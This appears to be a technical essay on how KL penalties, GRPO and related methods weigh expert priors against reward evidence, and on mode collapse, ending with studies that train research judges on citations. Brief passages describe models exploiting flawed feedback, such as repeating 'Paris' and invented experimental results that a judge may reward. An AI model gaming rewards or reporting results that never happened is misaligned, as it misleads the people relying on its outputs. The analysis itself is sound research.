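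The usual way to make a language model's output more varied is to raise its temperature, which flattens the distribution over each token in turn. Slocum and colleagues' method instead flattens the distribution over whole texts, so the most probable texts remain the most probable. In their example, a chat model writing two-sentence stories produced many non-words at a temperature of 1.4. Training with an entropy weight twice the weight on the reference policy gave similarly varied stories with far fewer errors.

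But flattening the probabilities of texts has a different effect from flattening the probabilities of ideas. In the example with ten wordings for A and 100 for C, taking the square root of each text's probability and then adding gives 2.65 for A and 2.24 for C, so A leads by only 1.2 to 1. Adding first and then taking the square root gives 3.7 to 1, the correct result of applying an exponent of 0.5 to odds of 14 to 1. To discount the experts' opinions, developers should therefore group the texts by idea before flattening.

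A single exponent is the right correction only if experts are overconfident to about the same degree everywhere. It can't raise a probability of zero. It also can't fix the robots' priors, because flattening a normal distribution multiplies its variance by the same factor in every situation, so the variance would still be smallest where the data were missing.

### How often experts are right

Odds of 14 to 1 are well calibrated if the favored option turns out better in about 93% of such cases. If it turns out better in only 60%, the odds should be 1.5 to 1. The table shows the exponent that makes this correction and the reward advantage that C would then need if a unit of reward still counted as 2 nats.

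| How often the favorite is better | Justified preference (nats) | Exponent | Advantage C needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 2.64 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Studies of experts who judge ideas in advance mostly point to the bottom of this table. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, panels of five experts tried to pick the better of two ideas in their own area. The majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 49%. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could be from about 35% to 63%. The most accurate expert on each topic averaged 60%, but choosing the experts by their scores on the same pairs exaggerates their skill. A fine-tuned language model got 64%.

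The experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, not far above the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins. A policy that imitated these votes faithfully would often assign nearly even probabilities, so it would be less overconfident than the 49% might suggest.

Experts also do poorly when they rate ideas one at a time. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that experts had already rated, 19 from people and 24 from a language model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project, and other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average overall score fell from 5.4 to 3.4 for the language model's ideas and from 4.6 to 4.0 for the human ideas. A prior based on the first ratings would have favored the language model's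 ideas, but the later reviews did not support that preference.

The first ratings also did little to predict which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the project was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the language model's. With a correlation of 0.16, an idea rated one standard deviation above average would be expected to finish only 0.16 standard deviations above average. These figures are uncertain. With 19 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Disagreement among reviewers would also lower the correlation, even if the first ratings predicted quality well.

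Researchers seem to be better at judging work they have finished. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked authors with several submissions to a large machine learning conference to rank their own papers. Over the following 16 months, the papers they ranked highest averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were an author's first choice, although at most about half of all the papers could have been first choices. The authors' rankings also predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did.

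This supports giving experts some weight, but not odds of 14 to 1. The gap between top-ranked and bottom-ranked papers was widest at 35 citations, which 17% of the top group exceeded, compared with 7% of the bottom group. That is a factor of 2.5, or 0.9 nats. The authors also knew their own results, which someone choosing a research direction doesn't know yet.

### Whether confidence and agreement help

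Experts may know which of their judgments to trust. Sehwag and colleagues asked experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and about 20% of their answers were correct. The experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. If the same is true of research choices, flattening the prior with one exponent for every choice would discard this information. Developers should instead ask experts how predictable each choice is, and flatten the prior much more for choices they rate hardly predictable.

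Results from the social sciences are less encouraging. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results. The average forecast was informative but overestimated effect sizes. Expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. They recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to the ones likely to be accurate. Together, these two studies suggest that developers should check whether experts' confidence predicts their accuracy in a given field before using it.

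Agreement among experts can mislead as well, because they may all make the same mistake. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts forecast how AI tools would affect the time programmers needed for their tasks. On average, the economists predicted a 39% reduction and the machine learning experts 38%, but the tasks took 19% longer with the tools. This is one result about tools that are now old, but it shows that consulting a second group of experts can give little protection against error. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a company report on tests of web page designs, describes a panel of 15 experts that did no better than chance, and estimates that the panel was worth only about 1.8 independent experts.

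Shared mistakes are a particular problem for imitation. If all 15 experts choose A, a policy that copies them gives every other option a probability of zero, even if they are all making the same mistake. When developers assign a number of pseudo-outcomes to such a prior, they should consider how independent the experts are, as well as how many there are.

### Using a model's judgment as the prior

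Since experts do so poorly, developers might replace their judgment with a model's. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with experts on eight AI research problems. Each model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding model did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert on each problem in less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A strong penalty for departing from the experts' choices would probably make such a model worse at this work. However, both sides could learn from one experiment before designing the next, so the test doesn't measure how good their first guesses were.

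Bansal and colleagues tested models' first guesses about the effects of changes to machine learning systems. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases. The researchers report that every model they tested underestimated the size of the effects. Opus 5.5's predictions came closest, but they rose by only 0.61 standard deviations for each standard deviation of actual effect.

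For a prior, we need the reverse, which is how much actual change follows a given prediction. Dividing the share of variance explained, 0.49, by 0.61 gives 0.80, so a predicted improvement of one standard deviation was followed by an actual improvement of about 0.8 standard deviations on average. By this measure, the predictions were too large. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.7 for the other four models. A model's judgment would need flattening too, although less than the experts' judgments in most of these studies.

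### Estimating the exponent

Developers who have records of past choices and how they turned out can estimate the exponent from those records instead of borrowing one from another field. The logistic regression that estimates β from such records adds the experts' log-odds with a coefficient fixed at 1. If developers let the regression estimate that coefficient too, the estimate is the exponent.

In the example of the funder with 40 past choices, experts picked direction X 80% of the time. If X turned out better in 24 of the 40 cases, the estimated exponent, ignoring the early results, is ln 1.5/ln 4, or 0.29, with a 95% range from about −0.2 to 0.75. Forty cases would be enough to show that the experts were overconfident, but not whether their preferences contained any information.

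## How training departs from the posterior, and whether lost variety matters

During reinforcement learning, a model's answers often become better but less varied. If the target distribution puts most of its probability on a few answers, successful training removes the variety, and a better algorithm would remove it faster. But training can also fail to reach the target distribution, and several common implementations optimize for a different one.

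### How concentrated the target is

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that the target distribution often contains little variety. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the log odds between two answers by 100 nats. If the two were equally probable under the reference policy, the one with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable.

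The exponential tilt doesn't account for how uncertain the averages are, so noise can have a similar effect. If two equally popular directions had 100 projects each, and these averaged 0.51 in the first and 0.50 in the second, the difference could easily be luck, but at β = 0.001 the tilt would favor the first by 22,000 to 1.

Answers with equal rewards have the same relative odds in the target as in the reference, at any β. Ties are common when a program checks the answers, because every right answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. If the reference uses one valid method 99 times as often as another, the target does too.

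*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but both results follow from the same formula. It proves that the target gives a positive probability to every option the reference supports, and concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". But a positive probability can be too small to matter. In the research example at β = 0.04, direction A has a probability of about 1 in 2.8 million under the target.

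GX-Chen and colleagues also used a small problem to check that training can reach the target. The problem had two good regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and one with a reward of 1.0 that was 1.9 nats less probable under the reference. According to the log-odds formula, the two should be equally probable at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. Which region the trained policy favored did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

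### Raising the reward of rare good answers

To keep more good answers, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the target spreads its probability evenly over them. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers in a batch, find the one that is most probable under the reference policy, and call it the anchor.
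3. Give every good answer the anchor's reward, plus β times the number of nats by which the reference makes it less probable than the anchor.
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

In the research example, a threshold of 0.5 makes B and C good, and B is the anchor. At β = 0.1, B's reward stays at 0.5 and C's becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × ln 5, or about 0.66. The target then gives B and C about 47% each and A about 7%.

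C's reward has fallen from 0.9 to 0.66 because MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold. MARA also cancels the experts' preferences among the good options. That is sensible if those preferences only reflect habit, but the result no longer updates the experts' judgment about which good option to choose.

In the simplest test, the language model Qwen2.5-3B was trained to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. With the usual KL penalty, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers in all but one run, across a range of β values. With MARA, in many runs it wrote both about equally often and earned nearly the full reward.

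The results on realistic tasks were less dramatic. On creative questions, the original model and GRPO each gave an average of 4.0 distinct answers, while two versions of MARA gave 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model not used in training. In a drug discovery task, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than a leading method with the same number of evaluations. However, these molecules weren't more varied in their overall structure, and in one comparison they covered fewer structural groups (59 instead of 67).

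### Variety lost along the way

The target distribution cannot fully explain the runs that wrote only 1 or only 2. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the target keeps the odds they had under the reference model, which gave 1 the higher probability. Most runs settled on 1, but others settled on 2, even though 2 is always less likely than 1 under the target.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A model learns from the answers it samples, so it reinforces a common right answer more often than a rare one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of two answers, and a₁ and a₂ their advantages over the policy's average reward. If training follows the slope of expected reward exactly,

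rate of change of ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁ × a₁ − p₂ × a₂

Suppose a model gives one right answer 30% of the time, another right answer 20%, and a wrong answer 50%. Both right answers earn the same reward, so both have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.15 − 0.10, which is positive, so the odds shift toward the more common right answer. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the odds between the two right answers have grown from 1.5 to 1 to about 4.8 to 1.

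This collapse requires a worse answer, though Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable. If every answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change. A KL penalty also counteracts the drift. The best regularized policy still has odds of 1.5 to 1, and with enough exact training the penalty would restore them. When β is small, though, the penalty is weak, and developers may stop training long before it has much effect.

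Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for each outcome by the share of sampled attempts that produced it. Without a KL penalty, training then settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards, which would be 12.5% for A, 31% for B and 56% for C. The experts' policy does not affect these figures. Adding 1 to every reward would change them to 26%, 33% and 41%, whereas it would leave the probabilities from the exponential tilt unchanged.

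On a grid with several equally good endpoints, GRPO settled mostly on one of them, even with a bonus for varied behaviour. With inverse probability scaling, the model reached all of them, and the distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

### How GRPO weights evidence

GRPO draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If answers are simply right or wrong and a proportion p of them is right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The adjusted rewards are then

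right answer: √((1 − p)/p)

wrong answer: −√(p/(1 − p))

The gap between them is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Without the division it would always be 1, or 10 nats at β = 0.1.

| Success rate | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap | Nats at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.95 | −0.10 | 10.05 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 | 33 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | −3.00 | 3.33 | 33 |

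The gap in weight between a right and a wrong answer is therefore about five times as large on a very hard prompt as on one of medium difficulty. In practice, the size of the group limits this effect. With 16 answers, the gap is at most 4.1, which occurs when only one answer is right or only one is wrong. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups this size contain no right answer, so the model learns nothing from their rewards.

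Bayes' rule does not justify this weighting. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 100 (4.6 nats), whether the prompt is easy or hard. If only 1% of the answers to a hard prompt are right, about half of the accepted ones are wrong, yet GRPO gives acceptances extra weight on such prompts.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what happens when developers repeat the update while keeping the original reference policy. With an exact KL penalty, each round's best policy is an exponential tilt of the reference, but the gap depends on the success rate in the previous round. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the success rate pₙ after round n satisfies

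ln[pₙ/(1 − pₙ)] = ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + 1/(β × √(pₙ₋₁ × (1 − pₙ₋₁)))

where p₀ is the reference policy's success rate. For a prompt with a success rate of 1%, an ordinary tilt at β = 1 would raise it to 2.7%. GRPO's first round would raise it to 99.6%, and later rounds would take it closer to 100%. At β = 5 the rate goes from 1% to 7.0%, back to 2.2%, up to 3.8%, and eventually settles at about 3.1%. It swings because a higher success rate narrows the gap, which weakens the next update.

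Mroueh proves that any success rate at which this process settles is higher than the reference policy's. But the same prompt can have several such rates, and with some settings the process never settles. All correct answers to a prompt get the same adjusted reward, so they keep their original odds relative to each other.

Real training stayed far from these predictions. Mroueh trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems at β = 0.1, where the formula adds at least 20 nats to the log-odds of success, enough to raise a 1% success rate to more than 99.999%. The average success rate on test questions rose only from 21% to 37.5%. Some of the shortfall may reflect differences between the training and test questions, but the trained model was clearly far from the target. As the formula predicts, the model hardly improved on questions that the original model never got right.

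Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse GRPO's penalty as programmers usually write it. They find that its slope matches KL(π0‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. The policy at which training stops changing is then

π(x) = π0(x) / (1 − advantage(x)/β)

where the advantage includes the division by the standard deviation. In large groups this division has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation of the rewards. As the policy settles on one answer, the rewards vary less, and the penalty gets weaker just when it would be most useful for preserving variety.

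With two possible answers and large groups, the better one ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), which is 99.8% at β = 0.04, a default in widely used software. The bound is the same whether the answers always earn 0.51 and 0.50 or 0.9 and 0.2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. The reference policy hardly matters either, unless it gives the better answer a probability of exactly zero.

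The next table compares the methods on the research example at β = 0.1, assuming that each direction always earns its average reward.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | 0.012 | 0.083 | 0.906 |
| MARA, threshold 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.563 |
| GRPO as usually written, large groups | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.991 |

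Only the first row is the Gibbs posterior for the original rewards. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO would recover this posterior if it used a penalty with the same gradient as KL(π‖π0) and stopped dividing by the standard deviation.

### Errors in the penalty

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so developers estimate it from the answers they sample. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators, K1 and K3:

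K1 = ln[π(x)/π0(x)]

K3 = π0(x)/π(x) − 1 + ln[π(x)/π0(x)]

In the earlier example, the reference picks X 90% of the time and the new policy splits evenly between X and Y. K1 is −0.59 for X and 1.61 for Y, while K3 is 0.21 for X and 0.81 for Y. Both average 0.51 nats, the true divergence. Many developers prefer K3 because it varies less from one sample to the next.

Training depends on how the divergence changes as the policy changes, and an estimator that is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient. A small change in the policy shifts the average by altering both the estimate for each answer and how often each answer appears. Adding the estimate to the reward accounts only for the change in frequency, while adding it to the loss, which training minimizes directly, accounts only for the change in the estimates.

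For K1 the first effect is zero on average. The change in ln π(x), averaged over the policy's own choices, equals the total change in probability, which is zero because probabilities add up to 1. Putting K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty on average, whatever the value of β.

| Estimator | Position | Average slope | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
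| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | That of KL(π0‖π) for each token | Stable |

Shah and colleagues found these patterns when they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The last row shows the version that GRPO made popular. Using K1 in the reward did better than this version on every evaluation. At β = 0.05, its scores averaged 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% higher for Llama.

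These comparisons support using the correct slope, but they don't support a strong prior, because larger values of β lowered performance. The penalty was more useful when the training data came from older versions of the model, as often happens in large training runs. In that setting, the two stable versions of the penalty prevented breakdowns that occurred without any penalty, although none of the four versions has the correct slope there.

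β itself may change during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, the first work to apply RLHF to language models chose a desired KL divergence instead of a fixed β. An automatic controller raised β when the policy had moved too far and lowered it when the policy was too close to the reference. The final β then reflects how far the developers allowed the policy to move, and has no direct connection to the number or reliability of the outcomes.

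### Other ways to reach the target

Reward-weighted fine-tuning doesn't require estimating the penalty, but a few of the sampled answers can carry nearly all the weight. In the research example at β = 0.1, about five of every 100 samples are C's, and they carry around 91% of the total weight. By a standard measure, the effective sample size is only about six. If the reference produced C once in a million samples, a set of 100 would almost certainly include none.

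Fan argues that reward-weighted training therefore needs, in practice, a warm-up stage of ordinary imitation. In Fan's experiments with equal budgets, it performed about as well as standard methods, so it is a workable alternative when the reference policy already produces good answers.

Hwang and colleagues run many attempts in parallel and copy the promising ones. With unlimited attempts and perfect estimates of future reward, this method would sample from the posterior exactly. In practice, they estimate the average future reward, which is easier to learn than the soft value in the exact formula. At the end, they keep the attempt with the highest total reward instead of drawing one at random according to the weights. Their good results show that the posterior is useful for guiding a search, but not that the final answer should be a sample from it.

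Some researchers attribute lost variety to the direction of the KL divergence that training minimizes. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that minimizing KL(π‖π*) reinforces the first good solution a model finds, and proposes minimizing an approximation to KL(π*‖π) instead. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that the direction matters when a policy is too simple to represent the target π*, but a flexible policy reaches the same optimum either way. Both could be right, since a model might settle on one solution early in training even if the optimum includes several.

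Lost variety can also be hard to notice in ordinary test scores. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) points out that training often raises the chance of succeeding on a single attempt while lowering the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 100% but lowers it on another from 5% to zero. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 27.5% to 50%. With 100 attempts per problem, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

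### Whether a model should match a posterior

Korbak and colleagues consider distribution collapse a flaw in reward maximization itself, because nobody wants a language model that produces only the single best text. In one example, a language model received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The trained model repeated the word as many times as possible, even though extra mentions didn't increase the reward.

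In the Paris example, every text containing "Paris" earns the same reward, so the objective permits collapse but does not require it, and the collapse came from training. A reward with a unique maximum would better support the argument that the objective itself causes collapse, because the only optimal policy would then always produce the same text.

One commenter in an online discussion of the argument said that a model which makes decisions should usually converge on the single action that looks best given its beliefs, rather than choose at random. The commenter considered staying close to internet text an indirect way to get variety. For people who want ten different answers, the commenter suggested rewarding the model for a good set of ten, or for solving the problem on the assumption that its earlier attempts failed. The commenter still thought the penalty was useful in practice, because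 it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes so that the reward model can keep up.

Another commenter defended staying close to existing data in case people never learn to give good feedback on hard questions. A model that optimizes bad feedback too strongly will exploit the errors in that feedback. The commenter also thought the posterior was the right target for a model meant to predict the world, because the feedback then only selects among things the model already considers plausible.

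In *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page of collected forum comments, Korbak accepts part of the first objection. People may want collapse in a decision-maker, and staying close to the original distribution may then be only a means to an end. But staying close may be valuable in itself for a system that answers questions from human knowledge. Korbak adds that a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly, and that a prior from human text can supply some of what the reward model misses.

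Another way to encourage variety is to keep the penalty but change the reference policy. *SAGE*, a proposal for training reasoning models, does this where several solutions look plausible, so that the model explores the less common ones. However, the changed reference policy no longer represents only what people would have chosen.

### A portfolio of research projects

If a funder wants as many successes as possible and knows that the success rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, variety only lowers the expected number of successes. On average, ten projects in C would produce nine successes, ten drawn from the target at β = 0.1 would produce 8.6, and ten chosen by the experts' policy would produce 3.1.

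The answer changes if projects in the same direction succeed or fail together and one success is enough. Suppose direction X has a 60% chance of working and direction Y has an independent 50% chance. If a direction works, all its projects succeed, and otherwise they all fail. Experts pick X and Y equally often, and the reward is the chosen direction's chance of working. The table shows the probability of at least one success.

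| Policy | Two projects | Ten projects |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick X | 60% | 60% |
| Separate draws from the target, β = 0.04 | 63% | 71% |
| Separate draws from the target, β = 0.1 | 67% | 79% |
| At least one project in each direction | 80% | 80% |

Always picking the better direction does worst, which supports Korbak's concern about collapse. But planning the projects as a set does best, as the first commenter argued. Random draws are a good substitute for planning only when there are many projects and β isn't too small.

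The target also doesn't provide the right amount of variety for this purpose. Suppose X and Y each have a 50% chance of working, but experts pick X 95% of the time. The target keeps those proportions at every β. Ten draws would then include Y only about 40% of the time, and the chance of at least one success would be 60%, compared with 75% if the draws were deliberately split between X and Y. The experts' preference would justify a smaller share for Y only if they knew something about it that the rewards didn't reflect.

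To test the argument about bad feedback, suppose the way people scored the projects may have inflated C's average from a true value of 0.1 to 0.9. The averages for A and B are correct. Here is the true expected reward in each case.

| Policy | If C's true average is 0.9 | If C's true average is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick C | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
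| Half B, half C | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Always pick B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weak penalty gives almost no protection here. The strong one gives some, but always picking B beats it in both cases, because the penalty moves probability back to A, which does badly even though the experts like it. Staying close to people's choices protects against a bad reward only if those choices are reasonably good. That is a fair assumption about the coherence of a text, but a weaker one about research ideas, where experts often do little better than chance at picking the better one.

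A funder who can estimate the probability of the scoring error doesn't need the penalty to account for it. If the error is less than 50% likely, C has the highest expected reward, and otherwise B does. The funder could raise that estimate because the experts are reluctant to choose C, which would treat their judgment as evidence about C instead of as a reason to fund A. If the funder can't estimate the probability, splitting the money between B and C limits the loss to 0.2 whether or not the scores are wrong, while funding only one risks a loss of 0.4.

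Planning requires somebody who can see the whole portfolio. A model that advises many research groups in separate conversations usually can't, and if it always recommends the best direction, they will all get the same advice. If two such groups are choosing between X and Y, the model can't plan to assign one to each, but randomizing its recommendations at β = 0.1 raises the chance of at least one success from 60% to 67%. If the second group could tell the model that the first had chosen X, the model could recommend Y, and the chance would rise to 80%.

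## Training research judgment on citations, a worked case

Tong and colleagues trained one language model to predict which of two papers has more citations, then used its predictions to train another model to propose research ideas. Both training runs included a KL penalty, so we can ask what served as the prior, what served as evidence, and how much weight the evidence got.

### Predicting citations

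The training data came from 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv through 2024. Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the more cited one as better. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 26 and 18 citations qualifies, but one with 27 and 19 does not. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

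The thresholds remove near ties, but luck can still decide a label. If two equally good papers each have an expected count of 22 citations, and every citation arrives independently, the chance that their counts differ enough to pass the thresholds is still more than one in five. The real chance is probably higher, because papers that already have citations tend to attract more.

The judges started as general-purpose models that could follow instructions. A judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. The reward is 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO with eight attempts per pair, one pass through the data and β = 0.03.

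In the tests, each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a pair counted as correct only if the judge was right both times. Guessing at random would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero. The smallest model's score rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, so much of its improvement must have come from no longer favoring a position. The table shows the results for the two Qwen3 models.

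| Test | Pairs | 4B model, before and after | 30B model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as training | 1,000 | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |

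On the first test, the larger judge did slightly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking, the best large model in the comparison, at 81.6%. These test pairs were clearer than many of the training pairs, since their citation counts had to differ by at least 32 and by at least 50%.

The results on 2025 papers are the most convincing. Both judges gained 11.9 percentage points on papers that appeared after the release of the models they started from, so the models could not have remembered those papers. The judges also improved by 8 to 12 points in two stricter tests, one comparing papers linked to the same computer scientist, from the same quarter and subfield, and the other comparing papers on very similar topics. Famous authors and fashionable topics therefore can't explain all of the improvement.

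The biology result is weak. The gains amount to five more correct pairs for the smaller judge and nine for the larger one.

The peer-review test compared papers rated in the top and bottom 10% at a machine learning conference, excluding those on which reviewers disagreed most or were least confident. A judge trained on citations mostly agreed with experts about these extreme cases. But the test doesn't measure which was right when outcomes and expert judgment disagreed, which is when weighing one against the other matters most.

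Papers also get cited partly because they attract attention. In one pair, the judge correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would get more citations than a paper on extracting structured information from text. The judge's reasons included Google's prominence and the media attention that Google's reports receive. These are sensible reasons for predicting citations, but Google's prominence doesn't make the underlying idea better.

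### Proposing ideas

The idea generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. In training, it wrote eight proposals for each of 4,000 source papers, with β set to 0.001. The smaller judge compared every proposal with the other seven, and each proposal's reward was the share of its comparisons it won.

To test each generator, Tong and colleagues compared its idea for a paper with the original model's idea for the same paper. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which idea would get more citations. The larger generator won 81.5% of these comparisons on papers from the same months as its training data, and 83.0% on later papers. The smaller generator won 76.5% and 76.0%.

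Much of this improvement didn't depend on training the judge on citations. When the untrained judge supplied the rewards, the larger generator still won 73.0% of the time on papers from the same months and 70.5% on later ones. Training the judge added 8.5 points on the first group and 12.5 on the second.

Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The three voting models matched real citation counts on 84.4% of pairs of published papers, but they may be much less accurate on untested proposals. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 existing methods for judging research ideas. The best was right on 62.8% of pairs labeled from peer reviews and 60.6% of pairs labeled from later impact, compared with 50% for guessing.

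The proposals also describe experiments that never happened. One abstract from the trained generator reports that its method, which was never implemented, finds more correct answers than ordinary training does. The original model invents results too, but training against a judge that is given only titles and abstracts could reward more impressive invented results. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) raise the related objection that, because the judge was trained on papers with different goals, it may respond to a topic's popularity or the way an abstract describes its results.

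### Prior, evidence and weight

The prior in this study is a general instruction-tuned model. Its training data probably included many scientific papers, so it contains some human judgment, but nobody trained it to copy the choices of expert scientists. The probability it assigns to an answer comes from many sources, including a bias toward whichever paper is listed first.

The judge's evidence is one citation comparison per pair. The generator gets no outcome evidence. Its reward is the judge's judgment, so any mistake the judge learned from citations carries over to the generator.

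At the β of 0.03 that Tong and colleagues used, a reward of 1 counts as 33 nats of evidence. Taken literally, this means one label multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 3 × 10¹⁴. If the untrained model gave that answer 10% of the time, the target distribution would raise its probability to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of 1. That would be justified only if citation labels were wrong about once in 300 trillion pairs. If a quarter of them were wrong, the noisy-label formula would give a β of 0.91, and the same label would raise the probability from 10% to 25%. A β of 0.03 therefore treats one comparison as about 30 independent labels of that quality.

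The generator's β is even harder to defend as a weight on evidence. Winning one more of the seven comparisons raises the reward by 1/7. At β = 0.001, that counts as 143 nats of evidence and multiplies the odds by about 10⁶². A single comparison by a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time would provide 1.1 nats, and several comparisons by the same judge would share many of its errors.

However, this literal reading doesn't hold, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With eight attempts, the same label would count as 67 nats if half are right, 101 if only one is, and zero if all are right or all are wrong. So β = 0.03 doesn't correspond to any fixed error rate in this training.

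The test results also depend on how well the network generalizes from the training pairs to new ones, which the formula doesn't describe. The exponential tilt turns a prior and a reward for one pair into a target for that pair, but the judge has no label for a new pair. To treat that generalization as Bayesian updating, we would need a prior over general rules for predicting citations, like the prior over prediction rules in the PAC-Bayes bounds. The penalty in this study compares answers one pair at a time, and β = 0.03 would mean the same thing with 7,000 pairs as with 720,000.

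Tong and colleagues varied the amount of data, the size of the model and the field, but list only one β for each kind of model. The judge and the generator have different tasks and rewards, so comparing their two values wouldn't show the effect of β. The study is good evidence that a model can learn from past citations to predict citations, including those of later papers. But it doesn't show how much weight outcomes should get relative to expert judgment, because it has no expert policy for comparison.

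### Studies that start from human judgment

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing that question in *ReviewGuard*. They first trained a language model to imitate the reviews and ratings of 16,861 conference submissions. They then froze a copy as the reference policy and used GRPO to train the model on the citations of 5,567 accepted papers, with β = 0.1. The test set contained 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected but that later appeared elsewhere.

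On the 1,000 most cited of these, the rank correlation between ratings and citations was 0.49 for the human reviewers, 0.68 for the model that imitated reviews and 0.78 after training on citations. On 218 papers that first appeared after June 2024, the figures were 0.39, 0.60 and 0.65. In both comparisons, the imitating model's lead over the reviewers was larger than the gain from then training on citations. A model trained on thousands of reviews probably averages out the quirks of individual reviewers, and it may also use information about popular topics from its earlier training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, because it includes only rejected papers and so leaves out most of the ones they rated highly.

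The weight on citations was still very large at face value. The reward falls by 1.8 for each point between the model's rating and a target based on citations, so moving one point closer is worth 18 nats at β = 0.1. Yet the trained model did not get close to these targets. The 100 least cited of the 1,000 test papers averaged six citations, which corresponds to a target of about 1.2 out of 10, but training raised their average rating from 4.98 to 5.37. The model still became better at ranking papers.

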